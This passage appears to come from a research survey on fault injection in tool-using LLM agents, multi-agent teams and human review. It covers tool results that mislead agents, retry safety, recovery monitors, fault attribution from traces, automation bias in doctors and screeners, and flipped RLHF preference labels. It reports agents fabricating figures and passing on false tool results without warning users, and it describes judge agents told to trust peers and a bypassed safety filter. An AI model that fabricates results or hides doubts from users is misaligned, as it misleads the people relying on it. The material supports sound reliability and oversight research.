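Individual models varied widely around the averages for the code executor. Four OpenAI models (two small versions of GPT-5.4 and two open models) solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems alone. With the corrupted executor, they adopted the false result on 49.1 to 60.2% of the problems they could already solve. Muse Glimmer, which was about as good at arithmetic, did so on only 4.7%. The stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted false search results on 33.3 to 40.0% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

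Some models used a false value even though their output mentioned the conflict. When two Qwen models adopted a false arithmetic result, their output mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false search or arithmetic result included a warning to the user.

Whether a model adopts a false value also seems to depend on where the value comes from. Six models adopted a false arithmetic result in 40.2% of cases when it came from the code executor, but in 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source may not fully explain the gap. With web searches, the source made little difference.

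A tool can mislead an agent that accepts whatever it returns, even without an injected fault. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained classifier as a tool for sorting scientific papers by subject. The classifier was right in only 30 to 71% of cases, depending on the group of papers. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with it 60% of the time, and one with 7 billion agreed 98% of the time. The tool also offered a score that flags doubtful cases, but in 83% of queries the larger model made a single call, read the label and stopped. The agents had instructions to consult their tools before answering, which may have encouraged this reliance.

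### When a misleading tool is worse than none

A drop in accuracy after an injection shows that the fault did harm, but finding out whether the agent would have been better off without the tool requires another comparison. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. Their agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The instructions and available actions stayed the same, while the search tool returned true evidence, no evidence or misleading paragraphs from other pages. The paper reports F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100.

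| Model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

These scores allow a rough estimate of how reliable a tool has to be. Suppose the tool misleads the agent throughout a share *q* of its tasks and works properly in the rest. If T, N and M are the scores with true, no and misleading evidence, using the tool is worthwhile as long as

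(1 − q) × T + q × M > N, or q < (T − N) / (T − M).

The limit is 22.5/40.1, or 56%, for Qwen and 13.1/63.0, or 21%, for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the more capable model, needs a more reliable tool because it gains less from true evidence and loses more from false evidence.

Misleading evidence may not have convinced the agents in all these cases. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so many of its low scores may come from searches that never reached an answer. But plausible evidence lowered scores as well as irrelevant text. When the search returned plausible but wrong pages on related subjects, Qwen scored 9.5, still well below its score with no evidence. On mathematics problems, it scored 52% when its calculator returned no results and 14% when the results were false. On the Wikipedia questions, its score recovered to 39.1 if only the first search was misleading and later ones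 were sound.

### A lost reply and a second payment

A wrong answer does no lasting harm if someone notices it in time, but tools can also change things outside the conversation. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier €80:

1. The agent sends the payment order.
2. The bank makes the payment.
3. The network loses the bank's reply, and the agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent sends the order again.
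5. The bank treats it as a new order and pays another €80.

The agent did what works for most timeouts. Its difficulty is that a timeout looks the same whether the bank paid or not.

| Agent's response | If the bank has paid | If the bank has not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order again | The supplier receives €160 | The supplier receives €80 |
| Assume that the payment worked | The supplier receives €80 | The supplier receives nothing |
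| Stop | Nobody knows the outcome | Nobody knows the outcome |

The usual safeguard is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats an order. A bank that has already paid an order with that key does not pay it again. This makes retries safe, but the agent still has to find out whether the payment went through. If its software crashes after sending the order, it may restart with no record of the payment, or with a record showing only that an order was under way.

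*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these safeguards separately in November 2026. The experiments used 96 recorded model responses, each requesting one of three actions: adding an alert, updating a support ticket, or moving a case to a new state. Xu injected faults such as crashes and lost replies. A separate log in the target system recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent software's reports. The table shows 100 runs per version on Linux in which the action succeeded but the reply was lost or late.

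| Software around the model | Runs with a repeated action | Runs with an uncertain outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simple versions | 66 | 100 |
| Keys and a record of actions, but no check after the fault | 0 | 100 |
| Keys, a record and a check with the target | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title comes from the result in the middle row. The keys prevented every duplicate, but without a check the software never established whether an action had succeeded. The last version looked for evidence in the target system, a step Xu calls *reconciliation*, and resolved every case. After crashes and repeated deliveries, the simple versions repeated actions in 117 of 200 runs and the full version in none.

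The simple versions avoided duplicates in 34 of the 100 runs because, for one of the actions, the target allowed a case to change state only if it was still in the expected earlier state. The target therefore rejected the second request. A bank could not rely on such a rule for payments, because a customer may want to pay the same amount twice.

This protection slowed the full version to about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also would not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Xu's own team had built both the agent software and the target system, and the language models made no decisions during the tests. A real service that ignores the key would still pay twice.

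### What recovery methods achieve

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that coordinates an agent's steps and matches its response to the type of fault. Many agents instead respond to every fault in the same way, by retrying or making a new plan. The orchestrator retries after a timeout, repairs the arguments after a format error, searches again if the evidence is out of date and consults another source if two replies conflict. It limits the number of attempts and then checks the result.

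In simulated tests, the recovery method completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for replanning from the beginning. Its advantage was largest when only one recovery attempt was allowed, with success rates of 94.0% for the method, 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. In a separate test with plausible but wrong tool results, the final check left no wrong answers undetected.

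These results are probably close to the best case. The main tests used simulated tools and no live language model, and the recovery rules covered the same fault types that the researchers injected. A sixth of the main runs had no faults, which raises every method's success rate. A smaller test with a live model still used local tools and controlled faults.

The improvement was smaller in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, where live models used real files and databases. They added a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code. After a visible error, the stronger model reviews each step and can advise the agent. Before the agent finishes, the code checks whether the agent's figures appear in the tool replies or follow from them. The share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

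An earlier version asked the monitoring model whether an answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. The code works better, but it compares an answer only with the replies that the agent received. If a tool returned half a table and the agent summed it correctly, this check alone would pass the answer. To catch the mistake, the monitor would also need the expected number of rows.

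Simple instructions have a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced average adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor and from 75.4% to 70.0% for web searches. Accuracy when the tools worked hardly changed. Labelling search results as low-reliability had about the same effect, with adoption at 70.3%. Additional training gave small or inconsistent gains, and some training methods made the models less accurate when their tools worked.

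Detecting a bad result helps only if the agent has a better source for its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeats a search and rejects the result if the replies differ too much. When most of the evidence was misleading, the filter rejected nearly all of it, but Qwen's answers improved only modestly because the model had to rely on its own knowledge. The same filter worsened the answers of a Llama model, which scored only 2.9 out of 100 without evidence.

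## Faults in messages and model calls among teams of agents, 2025 to 2026

Many AI systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions, called its *role*. One agent may plan the work, a second carry it out and a third check it. The agents usually exchange ordinary sentences, so a message missing its second half can still seem complete. In May 2025, *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* proposed applying chaos engineering to such teams, and large experiments followed in 2026. Testers can inject faults in at least four places.

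| Place | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| One agent's model reply | Cuts off the text that the model returns |
| A message between agents | Loses it, delays it or removes part of it |
| A role | Tells a checking agent to trust another agent completely |
| Shared memory | Deletes the early part of the conversation |

Suppose a user asks for a program that prices museum tickets at €12, with half price for visitors under 18 and free entry for members.

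1. The planner's model writes out all three rules, but the connection breaks and only the first sentence arrives: "A ticket costs €12."
2. The coder sees nothing unusual and writes a program that charges everyone €12.
3. The tester, which sees only the plan and the program, checks that a ticket costs €12. The test passes.
4. The team delivers a program that charges children and members the full price.

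If the coder had received an error message instead of the plan, it would probably have stopped. A tester with access to the user's original request could also have caught the mistake by pricing a ticket for a ten-year-old and getting €12 instead of €6.

### Altered model replies in AgentChaos

Agents commonly reach their language model through web requests. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), intercepts the model's replies to these requests and changes them before the agent reads them, so the agent's own code doesn't need to change. The AgentChaos code repository, published by IntelligentDDS, describes a check after each run that excludes tasks in which the fault never occurred.

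The tool has six basic faults: an error message, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters and a wrong format. Each can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call in it, and can occur once, at every call, at the first three calls, or at each call with a probability of 30%. These options give 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations, and eight combined faults and nine tests of position bring the total to 65.

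The researchers rebuilt five agent systems on the same software and ran them with four language models. The table, from AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, shows results for four of the systems on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Each figure is the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
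|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Only MapCoder's last place is the same for all four models, although the project's web page describes the whole ranking of the teams as identical. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. The fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but on a different set of tasks. That figure means little without Mini-SE's score in fault-free runs, which is the most it could lose.

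MapCoder, which passes its work from planner to coder to debugger, had the largest losses. Its performance fell by up to 62.4 points with faults at every call, up to 83.9 with a single early fault, and up to 86.4 with a combination of faults. Since faults at every call include faults at the early calls, the 62.4 figure is presumably an average over several types of fault.

Truncated and empty replies did more harm than error messages and timeouts. Agents typically notice an error and try again, but they may pass on half a plan as if it were complete. Among faults in the text of replies, only garbled characters lowered performance by less than 7 points, which fits the earlier ChaosLLM result that agents handle obvious nonsense fairly well.

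The tests may overstate the harm from server errors. In the project's sample log, the agent receives the text "HTTP 500: Internal Server Error" as if the model had written it. A real server error also carries a status code, which ordinary software can use to retry the request before the agent reads anything.

### Corrupted plans and roles in MAS-FIRE

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, define 15 types of fault in seven classes. Four classes cover a single agent's planning, memory, reasoning and actions. The other three cover the team's role configuration, user instructions and communication. The researchers injected the faults by rewriting prompts, changing an agent's output before it reached the recipient, or misdirecting messages. A language model wrote the faults that had to sound plausible, such as invented facts.

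The tests covered three teams, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT is a pipeline that writes programs. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends doubtful answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop online together. The main measure is the share of originally solved tasks that a team still solves when a fault is injected.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
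|---|---|---|
| Plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

According to the paper's abstract, iterative designs like Table-Critic's neutralise over 40% of the faults that collapse linear workflows. This figure seems to come from the difference of about 45 points between the scores in the first row, not from a count of faults. The two teams also do different work, so the correction loop may not explain the whole difference. Vague instructions are also a questionable test of resilience. If "sort by revenue descending" becomes "organize the data appropriately", a team may fail because it was not told to sort by revenue.

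Jia and colleagues sort the ways in which teams tolerate faults into four tiers:

- *Mechanism*: the team's structure, such as automatic retries or a correction loop. For faulty tool calls, these defences responded in at least 85% of cases and always repaired the call, but the whole task then succeeded in as few as 61% of cases.
- *Rule*: fixed code, such as a filter for duplicate messages. MetaGPT's filters handled every communication fault, and the team still solved over 93% of its tasks.
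- *Prompt*: written instructions that keep an agent to its role.
- *Reasoning*: the model's own ability to notice a contradiction or a missing fact.

The prompt tier has a reported response rate of 100% for corrupted roles, but this does not show that agents handled the fault well. The tier counts as active whenever a fault changes a prompt, even if the agent then accepts every wrong answer.

For the test in the last row of the table, the researchers instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept the other agent's answers without checking them, then corrupted those answers. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway, which kept the task from failing. The test measures instruction-following as much as resilience, since a judge that ignores a harmful instruction by accident might also ignore a useful one.

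### Lost and incomplete messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged only the messages between agents. Their October 2026 study used 100 tasks, including website administration, online shopping, forum questions and software repair. They matched each faulty run with a clean run of the same task, team and model, and repeated every combination three times with three models. The main experiment had 18,900 runs and compared three arrangements:

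- *Sequential*: a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a deciding agent.
- *Flat*: the same chain, but the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.
- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence.

With faults injected, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Much of this gap comes from the choice of faults, because five of the six in the main experiment occurred when the worker handed over its evidence, the only stage at which the flat team has a second route. When an earlier message was lost or corrupted, the three arrangements differed by less than 0.7 percentage points overall.

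The effect of losing a message depends on whether the team can still get the information afterwards. The table shows the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash on website administration tasks that it had completed without faults.

| Arrangement | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Worker's evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
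| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker consults the website repeatedly, so it may see a lost table again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost tool result, 82 received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no later table all failed. On forum, software repair and office tasks, the teams never fetched the information again, and no run succeeded after losing a request or a tool result.

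The most harmful type of fault also varied with the task. In the flat team, corrupted evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of the shopping runs and all the software repair runs to fail.

Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, meaning the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2% for incomplete messages, 26.3% for corrupted ones and zero for evidence that never arrived or missed its deadline. Some of these failures did not lead to a wrong answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message with three missing fields and the team still answered correctly, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete.

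A second route did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. The flat team had far fewer failures of other kinds, so silent failures made up over half of its total.

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 72 of them. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if anything was missing or inconsistent, fixed the other 34. The two methods fixed no failures in common, so a team of agents needs both.

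Fetching evidence again works only if the fault doesn't affect the new copy. In a test with 18 runs per condition, the combined protection recovered all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the first handover, and none when it also affected the replacement. The flat team completed all 18 runs in both cases, but failed every run when the fault also affected its second route.

### Finding the fault in the record of a run

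Engineers who investigate a failed run usually work from a *trace*, a record of its model calls, tool calls and messages. A tester who injected the fault can remove the fault's type and location from the trace and measure how well a monitor identifies them.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AgentChaosBench, a fault injection test separate from AgentChaos. They ran five teams of agents on five tasks each, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which produced 275 traces. The faults include a broken tool, a 15-second delay, a request sent to the wrong agent, and a safety filter that lets a forbidden request through. Every agent used the same small model at its most predictable setting, to limit differences between runs that the fault didn't cause.

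| Test | Fault type correct | Location correct |
|---|---|---|
| AgentChaosBench, best results | 24.8% | 31% |
| AgentChaos, existing methods | under 53% | under 56% |
| *VERSE* | 62.0% | 36.9% |

Models with up to 14 billion parameters picked the correct fault from AgentChaosBench's ten only 13.6 to 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The best monitor correctly named both the type and the location of the fault in 22% of cases. In the AgentChaos tests, monitors recognised truncation, the most harmful fault, in only 4.3% of cases.

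Part of the difficulty on AgentChaosBench comes from how the test works. An oversized reply, for example, is one at least 1.3 times as long as in the clean run, which a monitor can't judge from the faulty trace alone. Also showing the monitor the clean run improved detection of this fault by up to 55 percentage points, but the bypassed safety filter remained a problem. The researchers also shortened the traces to make them manageable. In their example, a record of 13,802 characters became a line of 245, which could easily leave out a corrupted passage.

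*VERSE* (2026) tested a monitor on 1,354 traces with one injected fault each. The monitor located the fault to within one step in 57.3% of them. Missing content was particularly hard to locate exactly, because there is no message to point to. When an injected fault ended a run too early, the monitor always named the message just after the right place. On 208 real failures, only 22.6% of its first choices matched a step that human annotators had marked, so success with injected faults may not carry over to real ones.

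Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times. In the museum example, a monitor that blames a later message from the planner has the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore defines separate scores for agents and steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares.

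Some tools leave the diagnosis to engineers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents llmmas-otel, which records matching traces with and without a fault for them to compare. Even a correctly identified symptom may have several possible causes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, lost data packets, a broken connection and a stalled one could all appear to the agents as a timeout.

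### The model or the arrangement of the team

Four studies allow a rough comparison of how much a team's resilience to faults depends on the model and how much on how the team is arranged. The earliest, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), tested teams with faulty members. The rows below use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

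| Study | Between models | Between arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Average loss of 11.8 or 14.8 points | Average loss of 5.5 to 23.7 points |
| AgentChaos, HumanEval | Average loss of 24.9 to 28.1 points | Average loss of 19.1 to 47.8 points |
| Jia and colleagues, largest reported gaps | 64 points | 71 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | A different model rescued 0.2–4.5% of failed runs | The flat arrangement rescued 19.3–27.0% |

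In three of the four studies, the arrangement clearly mattered more. Jia and colleagues found two gaps of similar size, both caused by the instruction to trust another agent. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o lost more points than GPT-3.5, but both lost about 22% of their fault-free score. The AgentChaos result depends almost entirely on MapCoder, because the other three teams' average losses are within two points of one another. Iannillo and colleagues found weak evidence that an agent's framework matters more than its model's size when a single agent's tools fail.

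Teams with the same type of arrangement can differ in resilience. Hierarchical teams were the most resilient in 2024, but they did as badly as sequential ones in the October 2026 study. There, the supervisor received its evidence from one worker by a single route, so one lost message was enough to stop the team.

A better model can still make a team more resilient, but the benefit can depend on the team's design. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) reworded programming tasks without changing their meaning, and teams with GPT-4o lost less performance than those with GPT-3.5. The most resilient team in that study also had an agent that chose among several plans. When Jia and colleagues planted invented facts in MetaGPT's messages, the team still solved 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT keeps all its messages in a shared pool, where GPT-5 could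 compare a claim with the original task. The stronger model made little difference in Camel, which has no such pool.

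## Human-in-the-loop faults in advice, supervision and feedback

In many systems, a person is the last check on an AI's output. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis before treating the patient, and a supervisor approves an agent's payment before it reaches the bank. People also influence AI systems by giving them instructions and rating their answers. Faults can pass from the AI to the person or from the person to the AI, and each direction needs its own kind of test.

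Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses. To test the doctors, an experimenter changes a suggestion from "pneumonia" to "heart failure" and records how many notice. The doctors are the safeguard, and a doctor who accepts the altered suggestion commits a human-in-the-loop fault. To test the model, the experimenter imitates a human mistake, such as a doctor leaving out half the symptoms, and checks whether the model asks for the rest. Trials that test doctors are small because they need real participants. A program can imitate thousands of human mistakes, though not always convincingly.

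### Where operator faults come from

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues includes operators' mistakes but gives little detail about their causes. *A Classification of Faults Covering the Human-Computer Interaction Loop* extends it by treating the operator as part of the system, with faults and failures of their own. It sorts faults into 24 types according to where the cause lies, which ability it impairs, and further distinctions such as whether somebody acted on purpose. Most of its examples come from aviation.

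| Origin | Perception | Judgement and memory | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own conduct | Leaving glasses at home out of vanity | Skipping a training course | Typing in gloves |
| The operator's body or mind | Colour blindness | Cognitive biases, dementia | Parkinson's disease |
| Another person | Someone stands in front of the screen | Someone interrupts a decision | Someone bumps the operator's arm |
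| The environment | Sunlight washes out the display | Thin air slows thinking | Turbulence shakes the hand |

The distinctions matter because different faults need different repairs. For example, a larger button helps a pilot in turbulence but doesn't help a pilot who has misunderstood the situation.

Nearly all the experiments with AI advice concern judgement, particularly *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. The classification places cognitive biases in the operator, which puts slightly too much blame on the operator when the wrong suggestion came from a machine. In that case, the original fault is the machine's under the origin rule for the five layers.

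### Fictional threats for radar crews and airport screeners

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers were surprisingly unreliable at spotting enemy submarines, and psychologists began to study how attention fades when there is almost nothing to see. One remedy was to show observers artificial targets, which inspired Weinberg's hidden bugs. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle behind today's airport tests to the psychologist Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

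Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation authority's Threat Image Projection (TIP) system, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise get no practice or feedback.

The largest analysis of such data, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of the images. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately revealed whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it, so the test did not let through a real weapon in the same bag.

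A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some fictional threats are easier to see than others. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the first half-year, 93 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, ideally need 0.9. For that reliability, the formula gives k = 3.86, meaning 3.86 times as many threats, or about 360 per screener. By the last half-year, hit rates had passed 90% and the screeners hardly differed any more, so the requirement had doubled to 728, more than any screener saw. The trials with doctors below used between 3 and 12 wrong suggestions per person, so they can compare groups of doctors but can't certify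 an individual doctor.

The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these, a lower rate than for the fictional items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. TIP therefore ranks screeners sensibly but overstates how often they find real items. Mills's formula has the same problem when seeded bugs are easier to find than real ones.

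Some of the fictional threats are unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

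Another weakness of the hit rate is that a screener who raised the alarm at every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms. A test of people who check AI output needs to include both correct and wrong outputs and count how many of each they reject.

### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. They told the radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those 12 mammograms correctly, and inexperienced ones about one in five.

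The published figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions but give no score for unaided reading, so part of the drop may be due to mammograms that were difficult to read anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and warns against applying the figures to clinical practice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

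Such trials began to use language models in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which recommendations each participant had received.

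| Participants | No advice | Correct or ordinary advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Physicians with ChatGPT-4o | – | 84.9% | 73.3% (three of six cases wrong) |

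The last row understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it averages three faulty cases with three sound ones. The adjusted difference between the groups was 14.0 points. If the sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided accuracy, so the calculation used for agents with misleading search tools also works here. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Advice like this therefore improves accuracy on average only if the biased model supplies it in less than 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of cases.

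Smaller studies found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found 62.5% accuracy with correct support and 40.0% with incorrect support. Experience seems to reduce the effect of incorrect advice but not eliminate it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, also concludes that experts are less inclined to follow incorrect advice.

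### Mistakes that the AI made by itself

Experimenters can also wait for real errors instead of planting them. Real errors are more realistic, but the experimenter can't choose them, and they may cluster in the hardest cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer with cited sources from a language-model system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

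In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations were not assigned at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more tempting for other reasons. The gap is still large enough to raise doubt that citations alone protect against wrong answers.

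An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study in which ten mammogram readers used a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter looks at those images. In cases where the tool raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it than without it. A test that injects only false alarms could therefore overlook the more dangerous fault, a missed cancer.

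A physician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* controlled for this by showing physicians the AI's suggestions in half of the design and generating them out of sight in the other half. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of the relevant consultations when they could see its suggestions and in 40.4% when they couldn't. Matches occurred even without visible suggestions because difficult cases mislead both physicians and AI. The difference of 16.5 points was not statistically significant, and counting every match as over-reliance would have more than tripled the estimated effect.

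### Routine approval and late takeover

A supervisor approving an agent's requests can only accept or reject them, which is a simpler task than making a diagnosis. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* measured this choice in a pilot study, mostly with nurses. Participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A questionnaire about trust would have made them seem better at rejecting errors than they were. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, whether correct or not, so the acceptance rate evidently depends on the people and the task.

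Spending hours approving requests also resembles baggage screening. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites data from threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of real baggage. Under high workload, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster and faster. The screeners in Buser's data usually changed position after about 20 minutes. A company could test its supervisors the same way by planting a harmful request among the real ones, as long as the software blocks that request even if the supervisor approves it.

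When a driver has to take over from a car's software, the test should measure how long the takeover takes. In the earlier braking example, the car had 8 m to spare when the stopped vehicle came into view, or 0.4 seconds at its speed. If the software fails to brake, a safety driver has to notice the vehicle, realise that the car isn't reacting and press the pedal within that time, which is hardly possible. A test that scored only whether the driver eventually braked would count the takeover as successful even if the driver braked too late to avoid a collision.

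### Flipped preferences

Language models are also trained on human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. Testers imitate careless raters by swapping "better" and "worse" in a fraction of the pairs. The swapped labels are data faults like any other wrong labels, but they represent human mistakes.

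Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards, called the margin m:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

If a tester flips a share ε of the labels, the model sees A win with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Suppose raters really prefer A 90% of the time.

| Labels flipped | A wins in the data | Margin the model learns |
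|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the model still ranks A above B, but by less than a third of the true margin. A test that checks only which answer the model ranks higher would not detect the fault.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports roughly this pattern in trained reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The margin halved at 16% flips in that model and at 33% in a larger one, compared with 19% in the invented example. Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the undamaged model. At 50% flips, the picks were no better than random ones, although the damaged model's scores for them rose with the number of answers available. That rise isn't evidence of quality, because the highest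 of 64 meaningless scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

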